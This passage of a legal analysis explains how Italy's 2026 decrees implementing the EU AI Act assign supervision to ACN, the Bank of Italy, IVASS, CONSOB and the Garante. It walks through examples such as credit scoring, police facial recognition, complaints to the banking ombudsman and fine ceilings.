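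Until those rules exist, ACN can rely on the AI Act, the 2019 market surveillance regulation and the 2022 Italian decree. A company might argue in court that ACN cannot inspect before the Prime Minister has laid down the procedure. ACN could reply that its powers already come from EU law and Decree 179, and that the missing act governs only how it uses them. ACN's position seems stronger, but an early inspection would carry some legal risk.

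The register is less urgent. No system counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027, so the water utility's supplier has nothing to register before then. AgID needs its procedure for notified bodies sooner, because the testing firms that already certify medical devices must apply by 28 January 2028.

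## A bank's credit-scoring system: supervision by the financial authorities

Banks, investment firms and insurers had their own supervisors long before the AI Act, and Italy made those supervisors, instead of ACN, responsible for overseeing some of these firms' AI systems. Suppose a nurse in Turin applies to her bank for a €15,000 car loan in March 2028. The bank scores applicants with an AI system that it built itself and started using that January. The nurse scores just below the threshold, an employee glances at the result, and the bank refuses the loan.

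The Bank of Italy supervises this system. Studio Cataldi confirms that Articles 5 and 17 of the published decree make the Bank of Italy, the securities regulator CONSOB and the insurance regulator IVASS responsible for supervising high-risk systems in their sectors. The details here come from the June draft and could differ in the final text.

### Why credit scoring is high-risk

Point 5 of Annex III to the AI Act covers AI systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. According to the Act's preamble, a low score can cut people off from credit, housing, electricity or a phone contract, and such systems can repeat old patterns of discrimination, for example by sex, age or ethnic origin.

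The system's classification depends on its purpose, so the employee's glance at the result does not change it. The bank also cannot use the exemption for systems that do only narrow or preparatory work. That exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and scoring an applicant on her personal data is profiling.

The high-risk category excludes systems that detect financial fraud and covers only the scoring of natural persons. It therefore includes a score for a self-employed plumber but not one for a limited company.

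The bank is both provider and deployer, so it checks the system itself, without a notified body. Before using it, the bank must assess how the system could affect applicants' fundamental rights. This duty applies to private companies that score borrowers or price life and health insurance, but not to most other private companies that use high-risk systems. The bank must also tell applicants that it uses such a system.

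### How the three authorities divide the work

Italy kept the AI Act's default for finance, although it departed from the default for medical devices by choosing ACN. Under Article 74 of the Act, the authority that supervises a financial institution also supervises the institution's high-risk AI systems if they are directly connected with its financial services.

Article 5 of the draft divides these systems according to the service, not the type of company:

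| Authority | Services | High-risk systems on the present list |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Italy | Lending and other services under the banking code | Credit scoring of natural persons |
| IVASS | Insurance, reinsurance and the sale of insurance products | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance |
| CONSOB | Investment services under the code on financial intermediation | None |

If the bank offered the nurse a life policy to cover the loan and an AI system set the premium, IVASS would supervise that system even though the bank sold the policy.

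The cell for CONSOB is empty because, according to the government's explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica file, the current Annex III lists only uses that fall to the Bank of Italy and IVASS to supervise. Software that recommends investments to savers is not listed. The Commission can add new uses in the areas that Annex III already covers, so CONSOB could gain systems to supervise without a change to the Italian decree.

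Article 17 gives the three authorities the same basic powers over financial institutions that ACN has elsewhere, so the Bank of Italy can order the nurse's bank to correct its scoring system or stop using it. The financial authorities are in some ways better placed than ACN, because they can issue their own rules on how they use these powers, while ACN must wait for a regulation from the Prime Minister. They also do not depend on the state budget, since the Bank of Italy has its own budget and CONSOB and IVASS finance themselves through contributions from the sector.

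### What counts as a financial institution

The AI Act refers to financial institutions regulated by EU financial services law but does not define them, so the Italian government wrote a list of them. Ireland had also raised the lack of a definition in its comments on the Omnibus, which appear in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The list in Article 1 of the Governo italiano draft is long. It includes:

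- Italian banks, and banks from other EU countries that have a branch in Italy
- non-bank lenders in the register under Article 106 of the banking code, such as consumer finance companies
- Poste Italiane, the post office company, for its banking business
- payment and e-money institutions, crowdfunding platforms for businesses and managers of bad loans
- investment firms, fund managers, trading venues and crypto-asset service providers
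- insurers, reinsurers and insurance intermediaries

The list does not mention credit brokers, microcredit firms (which have their own register), or shops that let customers pay later. It also leaves out banks in other EU countries that lend to Italians online without an Italian branch. Pension funds are missing too, although their supervisor, Covip, contributed to the OECD report on AI in Italian finance by Nassr, Dymacz and colleagues (2026), along with the Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS.

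Technology suppliers are the most important omission. If the nurse's bank had bought its scoring system from a software company, that company would be the provider and the bank only the deployer. The same would apply if a credit bureau, which collects people's repayment histories, had sold the bank a finished AI score.

Article 17 gives the Bank of Italy AI Act powers only over supervised financial institutions, and the government's explanatory report confirms this limit. The supplier of a bank's credit-scoring system would therefore presumably fall under ACN, the general authority. Read alone, Article 5 might suggest that the Bank of Italy supervises everyone involved in the system, because it refers to systems used in lending.

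This split could matter if the supplier had trained the system on biased data. The Bank of Italy could stop the nurse's bank from using it, but only ACN could order the supplier to correct the product for all its customers. The two authorities would have to share what they found. Banking law also lets the Bank of Italy inspect companies to which a bank has outsourced important functions.

### The bank's other AI systems

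Most AI systems in a bank do not score borrowers. Under Article 9 of the draft, ACN supervises the systems outside the financial authorities' remit and works with those authorities, for example through formal agreements.

| System in the nurse's bank | Status under the AI Act | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Scores individual loan applicants | High-risk | Bank of Italy |
| Scores limited companies | Not high-risk | ACN, with the Bank of Italy |
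| Detects suspicious card payments | Not high-risk | ACN, with the Bank of Italy |
| Recommends investments | Not high-risk | ACN, with CONSOB |
| Answers customers' questions in a chat | Transparency duties | ACN, with the Bank of Italy |
| Ranks applicants for jobs at the bank | High-risk | ACN |

The last row is easy to get wrong because the government's explanatory report describes Article 9 as a rule about systems that are not high-risk. The article is broader than that. Ranking job applicants is high-risk, but ACN still supervises it because it has no direct connection with a financial service.

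ACN also appears to be responsible for enforcing the bans, even when a bank breaks them, because Article 5 gives the financial authorities supervision of high-risk systems only. If the nurse suspected that the bank had lowered her score for social behaviour unrelated to her finances, ACN would have to decide whether this was illegal social scoring. The Bank of Italy would check whether the same system met the high-risk requirements.

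ACN currently has more to enforce in banks than the Bank of Italy does, because the bans and the transparency duties already apply. Providers of older systems that generate synthetic content have also had to meet the Act's transparency rules for such content since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS.

### Asking the bank for an explanation

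Article 86 of the AI Act gives the nurse a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the bank of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The bank might explain that its employee followed the score, and that the nurse's existing debts and recent change of job lowered it most. Article 86 does not entitle her to the source code or the full formula.

This right applies only where EU law does not already provide one. For an ordinary consumer loan, the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive already does so when the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The nurse can ask for human intervention, obtain an explanation, give her own view and request a review of the decision. Italy transposed the directive through *Decreto legislativo 31 dicembre 2025, n. 212* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026).

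Article 86 should therefore matter more for loans outside the directive, such as a mortgage or a business loan to a self-employed person. Data protection law also gives people a right to information about automated decisions, but its main protections concern decisions made without real human involvement. Article 86 applies even when an employee makes the final decision based on the system's output.

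### Complaining to the Bank of Italy

If the nurse thinks the bank has broken the AI Act, she can complain to the Bank of Italy. Article 18 of the draft lets each authority handle complaints under its own procedure.

A complaint makes most sense if the problem probably affects other people too. For example, the system might treat time away from work as a sign of risk and so give worse scores to women who have taken maternity leave. The Bank of Italy could examine thousands of decisions, which no single applicant can do. It could then order the bank to change the system, and could also fine it. But it would not award the nurse compensation or order the bank to lend to her.

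### Going to the ombudsman

The nurse can also take her own case to the Arbitro Bancario Finanziario (ABF), the banking and financial ombudsman, an independent body supported by the Bank of Italy. Article 18 extends the ABF's remit to breaches of the AI Act by its member institutions. The ABF hears cases about credit scoring, and the insurance ombudsman, the Arbitro Assicurativo, hears those about life and health insurance pricing. The investment ombudsman has no such cases for now, for the same reason that CONSOB has no systems to supervise.

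The nurse must first complain to the bank in writing. If the bank rejects the complaint or does not answer within 60 days, she can apply to the ABF. Applying costs €20 and does not require a lawyer.

The ABF can find that the bank violated her rights and owes her an explanation. It can also award her up to €200,000 if she proves a loss. That would be difficult, because she would have to show that a lawful assessment would probably have led to a loan and that the refusal cost her something.

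The ABF cannot make the bank lend to the nurse, because Italian law gives nobody a general right to a loan. It also cannot fine the bank or ban the system. It decides cases based on the documents the two sides submit and does not commission its own technical experts. This procedure works for a dispute about a missing explanation, but it is a serious weakness if she claims that the model discriminates, because the bank holds most of the evidence.

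The ABF's decisions are not legally binding. If a bank ignores one, the ABF publishes that fact, and the customer can still go to court. In most areas this pressure works. Teleborsa's *ABF, 13.500 ricorsi nel 2025 (-3%)* reports these figures for 2025:

- Customers submitted about 13,500 cases.
- The ABF decided more than 12,500 cases, 56% of them substantially in the customer's favour.
- It awarded customers €11 million, of which banks and other firms had repaid €7.6 million.
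- Firms complied with 94% of decisions, leaving aside disputes about loans repaid through deductions from salaries or pensions.

Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Abf* notes that banks often resist the ABF's decisions on the loans in that last exception, and Teleborsa explains that some firms disagree with its position on them. The first decisions on the AI Act will also concern unsettled law, so banks may be less willing to follow them than a routine decision about a stolen card.

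The three financial authorities signed a memorandum on out-of-court disputes less than two weeks after the decree entered into force. According to Banca d'Italia (2026), they signed it to cooperate more closely, which could help customers whose case involves both a loan and an insurance policy.

### Older systems and earlier refusals

The high-risk duties for credit scoring start on 2 December 2027, as they do for other stand-alone systems. The right to an explanation under Article 86 has little effect before then, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

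As with the X-ray software, the launch date matters. If the nurse's bank had introduced its system in November 2027 instead of January 2028, the system would be exempt until its design changed significantly. Exempt systems may therefore score many applicants in 2028, although banks regularly update their models, which could end the exemption. The rule also gives banks a reason to introduce new systems before the deadline.

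PMI.it's *Credit scoring AI, obblighi UE al 2027 e tutele in vigore* (2026), an article for small businesses, emphasises that data protection law already applies, so a person whose bank refuses a loan today has some protection. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore cannot always avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee confirm the result.

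### Overlap with existing banking supervision

The Bank of Italy already examines how banks assess borrowers and control the risks of their models, and the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks. This supervision mainly protects banks' stability, while the AI Act is also meant to protect applicants, for example from a model that predicts defaults well but unlawfully discriminates against women.

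Gabricci (2025), a legal scholar, argues that algorithmic credit scoring adds risks of discrimination and opacity to the traditional risks of banking, and that supervisors must therefore rethink the principles of sound and prudent management. This is a reason for caution about Italy's choice of supervisor. The Bank of Italy knows credit models better than ACN does, but it will have to judge them by a different standard.

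The AI Act reduces the duplication. A bank that builds a high-risk system can meet most of the Act's quality management requirements by following the internal governance rules in financial law. It can also keep the system's logs with its other regulatory records. It must still meet the Act's own requirements on risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents.

The overlap between authorities remains because the decree, according to the Italian government's explanatory report, does not change the sector laws. The Bank of Italy could therefore act against the same scoring system under banking law, the AI Act or both. The AI Act also requires it to send the European Central Bank any findings that may matter for banking supervision.

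Ferrari (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, counts six authorities that may become involved with regulated companies: ACN, AgID, the Garante, the Bank of Italy, IVASS and CONSOB. Ferrari, a partner at the law firm DLA Piper, was writing about the June draft. A single loan will rarely involve all six. In the nurse's case, the bank would probably deal with the Bank of Italy and perhaps the Garante. ACN would also be involved if the bank had bought the system from a supplier.

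The supervisors' recent messages to banks have focused on security. In June 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Banche e AI, la Vigilanza frena la spinta dei fondi* (2026) reported that the banking supervisor wanted banks to move cautiously and test AI in their internal processes, with particular attention to cyber risks. In July, the Bank of Italy's *Comunicazione al mercato* (2026) called on the firms it supervises directly to strengthen their risk management and protect their IT systems. Banks still need guidance on how the Bank of Italy will check credit scoring for discrimination, and Article 17 lets the Bank issue rules on this before December 2027.

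## AI used by police, border guards and courts: supervision by the data protection authority

The Garante, rather than ACN, supervises high-risk AI that police, border guards and courts use. Suppose a man robs a jeweller in Florence at gunpoint in May 2028 and a street camera films his face. A witness thinks the robber used to work at the shop. Detectives use software to compare the face in the footage with photographs in a police database.

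Two Italian decrees govern this comparison. Decree 179 determines who supervises the software, and Decree 160 determines when the police may use it.

| Question | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Is the software high-risk, and what must its provider do? | AI Act |
| Who supervises it? | Decree 179, Article 5 |
| When may the police identify faces live in a public place? | Decree 160, mainly Article 8 |
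| When may they use facial recognition on recorded footage? | Decree 160, Article 10 |
| Who is liable if the software causes harm? | Decree 160, Title II |

According to the Senate's file, the government sent Parliament the draft of Decree 160 on 24 June 2026, nine days before the draft of Decree 179. The Official Gazette published the final text of Decree 160 on 15 September. The details of Decree 160 below come partly from commentary on that text and partly from August press reports that predate its publication. The details of Decree 179 come from the June draft unless otherwise stated.

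### Uses that need an independent supervisor

Under Article 74(8) of the AI Act, each member state must assign supervision of certain high-risk systems to its data protection authority or to another authority that meets the same conditions of independence, which are set out in the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in policing. The authority must act with complete independence and take instructions from nobody. The state can dismiss its members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the requirements of the job.

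| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the purpose falls within one of the areas below | Software that identifies a robber from camera footage |
| Law enforcement | Software that assesses how reliable a piece of evidence is |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Software that helps officials examine an asylum claim |
| Justice and democratic processes | Software that helps a judge apply the law to the facts of a case |

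Article 5 of the draft makes the Garante responsible for all of these areas by referring to Article 74(8) as a whole. Studio Cataldi confirms that the published decree gives the Garante this role, and mentions biometrics, emotion recognition and justice. ANCE's summary of the August changes leaves out justice and democratic processes, but Italy has to name an independent authority for every area in Article 74(8).

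Many systems in airports, shops and courts fall outside the Garante's new role:

- A gate at Fiumicino airport that checks whether a traveller matches the photo in her own passport only verifies her identity, so it is not high-risk.
- A program that removes names from judgments before publication does administrative work and is not high-risk either.
- A department store that uses facial recognition to spot known shoplifters is not a police force. ACN would supervise the system under the AI Act, and the Garante would apply data protection law, which might well forbid it.

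The AI Act also protects the independence of judges. The Garante could check whether a legal research tool cites precedents that do not exist, but it could not review a judgment that a judge wrote using it.

The Garante supervises the whole system and its supplier. If a company in Genoa sold software to the Florence police, the Garante could order the company to correct it. The Bank of Italy has no such power over the supplier of a bank's scoring system.

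The AI Act also gives the Garante access to information that the public cannot see. Police and migration systems are registered in a closed section of the EU database of high-risk systems. If the police developed the software themselves, its technical documentation stays on their premises, and only Garante staff with security clearance can read it. The Garante will therefore need cleared staff who also understand machine learning.

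The Garante's supervisory role under the AI Act may not cover banned uses. Annex III lists biometric systems only "in so far as their use is permitted" by law. If the police used one to identify people live without a legal basis, that use would be banned rather than high-risk, and Article 74(8) would not literally cover it. Responsibility under the AI Act would then seem to pass to ACN, a government agency, in the kind of case where independence matters most. The Garante could still act under data protection law, and it would have a good argument that Article 74(8) must include illegal uses to achieve its purpose.

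### Looking for someone in a live crowd

Suppose the robber escapes, and the police want the cameras at Florence's main station to look for him. This is real-time remote biometric identification, which the AI Act bans for police in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people
- preventing a specific, serious and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
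- finding or identifying a suspect in certain serious crimes, including armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

The police can rely on these exceptions only if a national law allows it. Italy had no such law until Decree 160 took effect on 30 September 2026. Hermes Center (2026), an Italian digital rights group, argued in March that even the police should therefore not have been operating real-time systems. It also complained that outsiders could not check this, because the authorities had repeatedly cited state secrecy when campaigners asked for information. In 2021, the Garante had blocked one such project, the interior ministry's SARI Real Time, for lack of a legal basis.

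Decree 160 now allows real-time identification with authorisation from the judicial authorities. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) describes the procedure in Article 8 as ministers approved it:

1. The provincial police chief, or the head of another force, sends the public prosecutor a reasoned request.
2. The prosecutor decides whether the police can use the system, and how, when and for how long.
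3. In urgent cases the police can start first and inform the prosecutor, even by word of mouth. They have 24 hours to request authorisation, and the prosecutor has another 24 hours to decide.
4. If the prosecutor refuses, the police must stop and delete the data.

In an urgent case, the system could therefore run for almost two days before anyone outside the police approves it.

The police must compare faces with a database built for the specific operation, and delete it when the authorisation expires. They can fill it from existing police archives or with other lawfully acquired images. In the search for the robber, it might contain a few photographs of one man. The cameras would still scan everyone who walks through the station, but the software would compare their faces only with his.

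Il Post mentions only two purposes under Article 8, preventing serious threats and finding victims or missing people, and the robber fits neither. But Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a commentary on the published decree, adds people whom the police have sufficient grounds to suspect of certain crimes and, in some cases, fugitives. The two accounts probably differ because Article 8 covers prevention, while the decree's changes to the code of criminal procedure cover the search for suspects. This would also fit deputy justice minister Francesco Paolo Sisto's remark that the prosecutor would have control in some cases and a judge in others.

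Il Post points out that Italian criminal procedure usually leaves comparable authorisations to the judge for preliminary investigations, because the prosecutor represents one side of the case. The AI Act requires approval from a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority. Italian prosecutors may qualify, since they belong to the judiciary and do not take orders from the government. Italian law already lets them authorise some preventive wiretaps.

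The EU Court of Justice has been stricter about access to phone records. In a 2021 case from Estonia, it held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation cannot authorise such access for that investigation. Italy then gave the decision to judges. A defendant could use the same argument against live facial recognition that only a prosecutor has approved. The argument is weaker when the police are looking for a missing child, because there may be no criminal case in which the prosecutor is a party.

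The police must notify the Garante each time they use real-time identification. The AI Act requires them to notify both the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority, and the Garante fills both roles in Italy.

### Comparing a face in recorded footage

The detectives originally planned to compare the recorded face with stored photographs. Article 10 of Decree 160 lets video surveillance systems include facial recognition software for this kind of later recognition, but the police can switch it on only after a crime and only to identify people they already suspect.

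Il Post explains that the software converts a face into a series of numbers, based on features such as the distance between the eyes, and compares that series with stored ones. It then returns a list of candidates with a similarity percentage for each. A candidate with a high percentage can still be the wrong man, particularly if the street camera filmed the robber from above or in poor light.

The witness's tip therefore matters legally. Vinciguerra reports in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (2026) that the police can use the software to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect, but not to search large image archives for a suspect. The detectives can compare the footage with the former employee's photograph only because the tip gave them a suspect.

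On this point the Italian rule appears stricter than the AI Act. The Act generally requires authorisation within 48 hours when police use later recognition to search for a suspect, but it exempts the initial identification of a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime. It also lets member states adopt stricter rules.

The scope of the Italian limit is less certain. For years the police have used another system, SARI Enterprise, to compare a face with millions of photographs in their archive. Il Post describes Article 10 as being about video surveillance systems, so the police might argue that it does not stop them from running a picture from the jeweller's own camera through SARI. If Vinciguerra's broader description is right, such a search would be illegal without a suspect. A court will probably have to settle this, unless the Garante and the interior ministry agree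 on an interpretation first.

Decree 160 has special rules for places and events that raise particular concerns about public order. According to Vinciguerra, these include squares, stadiums and marches. The police can store images there, but cannot process them biometrically until someone commits a crime. Studio Cataldi adds that the police can link faces to the identity details on entry tickets, and that the system automatically deletes the data after seven days.

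If a spectator at a football match throws a flare and injures someone, the police could run facial recognition on the stored images and find the name on the spectator's ticket. The images of all the other spectators should be deleted after seven days without a crime. A protest march has no tickets, so the police would store faces without names. Some people may still stay away from a march if they know the police can identify them later.

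Ministers tightened these rules in August. noze reports that the final version sets minimum requirements for the reference database, requires the police to delete data, and prevents them from adding later material to an existing database. Local authorities, which own many street cameras, help install and maintain the equipment.

According to Vinciguerra, these changes followed a warning from Brussels, a week of friction between two governing parties (Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia), and resistance from the opposition. Dosi (2026) reports in *AI Act, il Garante Privacy interviene sui decreti attuativi* that the Garante had also asked for more safeguards on police biometrics in a separate opinion on the draft of Decree 160. Because pressure came from several sides, it is hard to credit any single change to the Garante.

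### No databases from the open web, and no automatic arrests

NT+ Diritto reports that Decree 160 also bans the police from building biometric databases by collecting material from the web in bulk, without a specific target. The detectives could not, for example, compare the robber's face with millions of pictures copied from social media.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that create facial recognition databases in this way or through indiscriminate collection from surveillance cameras. The Italian rule therefore adds little to EU law, though it makes the prohibition harder for a police officer to overlook. In 2022, the Garante used data protection law to fine the American company Clearview AI €20 million over a database of this kind.

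The police cannot act against someone on the basis of a match alone, even a lawful one. Under Decree 160, a decision that could harm a person's legal position cannot rest solely on automated processing, and noze notes that final responsibility stays with the operator. The detectives would have to check the match themselves and look for other evidence, such as the former employee's phone records or the stolen jewellery.

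An officer who sees a biometric match marked "94% similar" may look for evidence that confirms it and overlook an alibi. From December 2027, the AI Act partly addresses this risk by requiring two competent people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Countries can waive this requirement by law for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

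### The Garante's requests of July 2026

On 14 July 2026, the Garante Privacy gave a favourable opinion on the draft of Decree 179, which it considered broadly consistent with the AI Act. It set four conditions, which do not bind the government, and made one weaker request.

Article 11 of the draft let AgID, ACN and the financial authorities publish guidelines, recommendations and good practices. It left out the Garante, although Article 5 made the Garante a supervisor like the others. The Garante asked for the same power, which it could use to tell every police force in advance how to test face-matching software for errors that affect one ethnic group more than others.

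**Procedure for fines.** Article 24 of the draft required the independent authorities to impose fines under their own sector's procedures. The Garante wanted an express reference to its own procedure, which is set out in Article 166 of the Italian privacy code. That article also allows the Garante to use half the money from its fines for purposes such as inspections and public information.

The AI Act makes the Garante a certifier as well as a supervisor. A supplier of biometric software can check its own product if it fully applies the relevant European standards. Otherwise, a notified body must check it. If the software is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the Garante acts as the notified body because it is the market surveillance authority.

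The Genoa company would therefore go to the Garante for its certificate. An ordinary notified body must have liability insurance unless the state accepts liability or is directly responsible for the assessment. The Garante asked the government to specify which option it had chosen. Without an answer, it would be unclear who pays if the Garante wrongly certifies a system and someone suffers harm.

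The certification role creates two more problems that the opinion does not discuss. The Garante might later have to investigate software it had approved. And if AgID audited the Garante as it audits private notified bodies, a government agency would be checking an authority that must be independent of the government.

Article 26 of the draft gave the Garante no role in regulatory sandbox projects that process personal data. The Garante objected that this conflicted with Article 57 of the AI Act, which requires data protection authorities to be involved in such projects.

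**Decisions about workers.** The Garante suggested that the government consider extending the ban on fully automated employment decisions to evaluations that significantly affect a worker's job. For example, a performance score could prevent someone from being promoted. This was an observation, so the Garante's approval did not depend on it.

Like AgID and ACN, the Garante gets no new funds for its tasks under the decree. It described its present budget as insufficient and asked for a general review of its funding, but did not make this a condition.

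The published decree seems to meet only some of these requests. ANCE and noze both report that the final version spells out the Garante's powers within its assigned role. This could refer to the power to issue guidelines, or to inspection powers, because the Garante's summary of the draft describes such powers for ACN but none for itself. Neither ANCE nor noze mentions the privacy code, liability for certification, the sandbox or evaluations of workers. The August change narrowed the ban on automated decisions in employment instead of widening it.

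If the decree does not mention the Garante's part in the sandbox, the AI Act still requires its involvement. An omission on liability would matter more, because the Act leaves that choice to each country.

### Whether AgID and ACN are independent enough

The Garante's opinion did not address an older dispute about the two main authorities, AgID and ACN, which are both government agencies. The Prime Minister appoints ACN's director general after a cabinet decision and can also dismiss them. The Prime Minister, or a minister the Prime Minister chooses, directs and supervises AgID. By contrast, each chamber of Parliament elects two of the Garante's four members for a single seven-year term.

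This matters most when the government's agencies have to judge other public bodies. Suppose INPS, the national welfare institute, used AI to decide which disability claims to check more closely. The system would probably be high-risk, and ACN would supervise it. If the system wrongly flagged thousands of claimants, ACN might have to order a correction that embarrassed the government that appointed its director.

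The Garante raised its objection in March 2024, before the government approved the bill that became Law 132. Its president, Pasquale Stanzione, wrote to Parliament and the government that the Garante already had the independence and expertise to apply the AI Act. He argued that AI and data protection were so closely connected that one authority should handle both. In an opinion on the bill that August, the Garante narrowed its request to responsibility for the high-risk systems in Article 74(8).

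In its November 2024 comments on the bill, the European Commission reminded Italy that authorities supervising AI in policing, migration, justice and democratic processes need the same level of independence as data protection authorities. The Commission therefore objected to giving those areas to ACN, but it did not find that government agencies could never enforce the rest of the Act.

The government kept both agencies and replied mainly through the legislation. Law 132 left the Garante's existing powers intact, and Decree 179 then gave it the areas that the Commission had mentioned. In effect, the government accepted the need for full independence in those areas and rejected it elsewhere. It also had a practical case for keeping the agencies, because ACN already has security engineers and AgID already works on digital standards, while setting up a new authority would have taken time and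 money.

Article 70 of the AI Act requires all the national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", so as to safeguard the objectivity of their work. It does not specify who appoints their directors, how long they serve or when the government can dismiss them.

Article 74(8) supports the government's position. It expressly requires the conditions that apply to data protection authorities, which would add little if Article 70 already required the same of every authority. Article 70 also lets member states distribute the work according to their organisational needs, provided they respect its principles. Germany's draft of September 2025 drew a similar distinction, proposing a separate independent chamber within the Federal Network Agency for the sensitive areas.

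Critics can cite a 2010 judgment against Germany on data protection authorities, in which the EU Court of Justice said that independence normally means a public body can act freely, without instructions or pressure. The Court also held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to break the rules. But the law in that case required "complete independence", and Article 70 does not use the word "complete".

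Article 70 probably allows a country to choose government agencies, but it does not allow ministers to tell those agencies how to decide a case. For example, a minister could ask ACN to make AI in schools a priority for the year, but could not ask it to drop the INPS investigation.

It is unclear how much protection the agencies need against indirect pressure, such as a director's fear of dismissal. A rule against giving them instructions in individual cases would help, but the Garante's summary of the draft mentions no such rule. The Prime Minister still has to adopt the regulation on ACN's inspections, which could include one. The regulation could also expose ACN to more pressure if it required ACN to consult the Prime Minister's office before acting.

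The Commission could bring a case against Italy if it considered the safeguards too weak. A company that ACN has fined might raise the issue sooner, by arguing before an Italian court that ACN lacked the independence the AI Act requires. The court could then ask the EU Court of Justice to interpret Article 70.

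## A company that breaks the rules: fines, orders and liability

Articles 19 to 25 of Decree 179 let the authorities fine a company that breaks the AI Act, order it to stop, or publicly name it. Decree 160 covers cases where an AI system harms someone or puts people in danger. It makes damages easier to claim and creates a new crime.

The amounts and article numbers for Decree 179 below come from the June draft, and the published decree may differ.

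### Nine ceilings and no minimums

Article 23 of the Italian government's draft sets nine maximum fines. Each is expressed as a fixed amount and a percentage of the offender's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, and the higher of the two normally applies. Article 99 of the AI Act sets three maximums for the same breaches.

| Breach | AI Act articles | Ceiling in the Italian draft | Ceiling in Article 99 |
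|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 5 | €35 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
| Providers' duties, including incident reports and correct classification | 16, 73, 80 | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% for Article 16 |
| Duties of foreign providers' representatives | 22 | €12 million or 2% | €15 million or 3% |
| Importers' duties | 23 | €10 million or 2% | €15 million or 3% |
| Distributors' duties | 24 | €7 million or 1% | €15 million or 3% |
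| Deployers' duties, including impact assessments and explanations | 26, 27, 86 | €1 million or 0.5% | €15 million or 3% for Article 26 |
| Notified bodies' duties | 31, 33, 34 | €3 million or 1.5% | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency | 50 | €5 million or 1.5% | €15 million or 3% |
| False or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | – | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million or 1% |

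The draft sets no minimum fines. Law 689 of 1981, the general statute on fines, sets a minimum of €10, so an authority can make a fine almost as low as it likes.

As the AI Act allows, Italy also penalises some breaches that Article 99 does not list. The most useful addition for ordinary people covers the right to an explanation under Article 86. The Bank of Italy could fine the bank in Turin for refusing to explain the nurse's credit decision, if Article 86 applied to her loan.

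For six of the nine groups, the maximum fine is lower in Italy than under the EU AI Act. The difference is largest for deployers. A private hospital group with a turnover of €2 billion that ignored the instructions for its X-ray software could be fined at most €10 million in Italy, whereas Article 99 of the Act would allow €60 million.

It is uncertain whether a country may lower the ceilings like this. Under the AI Act, these breaches "shall be subject to" fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and according to its preamble, the upper limits are there to strengthen and harmonise penalties. The Commission could argue that Italy has weakened a rule that should be the same across the EU. Italy could reply that "up to" sets a limit no country has to reach, and that a hospital using a faulty product is usually less to blame than the company that built it. The argument about blame is reasonable as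 policy, but an authority can already take blame into account when it sets an individual fine, without needing a lower ceiling.

The draft is also inconsistent about notified bodies. Article 20 lets AgID impose the fines "provided for" in Article 99 of the AI Act, which go up to €15 million or 3%, but Article 23 caps fines for the same breaches at €3 million or 1.5%. Most likely, Article 20 only determines which fines AgID can impose, and Article 23 sets the maximum amounts.

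A deployer can be fined more for misleading ACN than for the original breach. The hospital group could face a €20 million fine for giving ACN false information about its oversight of the software, twice the maximum for the poor oversight itself.

### Three calculations

Take the ceiling of €15 million or 3%, which applies to providers of high-risk systems.

A software company with a turnover of €2 billion faces up to €60 million, because 3% of its turnover is more than €15 million.

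A small company with a turnover of €10 million faces a fine of up to €300,000, or 3% of its turnover. The alternative limit is €15 million, but under Article 99 of the AI Act the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. Article 23 of the draft applies the same rule and expressly includes micro-enterprises and innovative start-ups.

For an individual, the draft halves both limits, to €7.5 million or 1.5% of turnover. It does not explain how to combine this with the rule that a micro-enterprise faces the lower limit, but the natural way is to halve both limits and then take the lower one. A self-employed developer who counts as a micro-enterprise and has a turnover of €200,000 would therefore face a fine of up to €3,000.

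The same method gives these maximum fines for other breaches:

| Breach | Large company (€2 billion) | Small company (€10 million) | Self-employed developer (€200,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €140 million | €700,000 | €7,000 |
| Provider's duties | €60 million | €300,000 | €3,000 |
| Transparency | €30 million | €150,000 | €1,500 |
| False information | €20 million | €100,000 | €1,000 |
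| Deployer's duties | €10 million | €50,000 | €500 |

According to the explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica file, the government halved the limits for individuals because they usually have less money than companies. The reduction applies to people who have their own duties under the AI Act, such as self-employed developers. The authorities cannot fine a company's directors or shareholders for the company's breach.

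Read literally, the rule for small companies means that no authority could fine a start-up that has not yet sold anything, even for a banned practice, because it has no turnover and 3% of zero is zero. ACN could still order it to stop.

Companies somewhat above the small-business limits face the highest maximum fines relative to their turnover. A manufacturer with a turnover of €200 million can be fined up to €15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover, while the maximum for the same breach is 3% for a company with a turnover of €2 billion.

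### Whose turnover counts

Suppose an American group with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion sells a banned system through an Italian subsidiary with a turnover of €40 million. The maximum fine is €35 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts, but €7 billion if the whole group's does.

The draft defines turnover as the total annual turnover of "the company or entity", taken from its latest approved accounts. This suggests that only a subsidiary's own turnover counts, not its group's. But the AI Act refers to the worldwide turnover of the "undertaking". In EU competition law, an undertaking can include a whole group, and the EU Court of Justice has applied that meaning to the maximum fines under data protection law.

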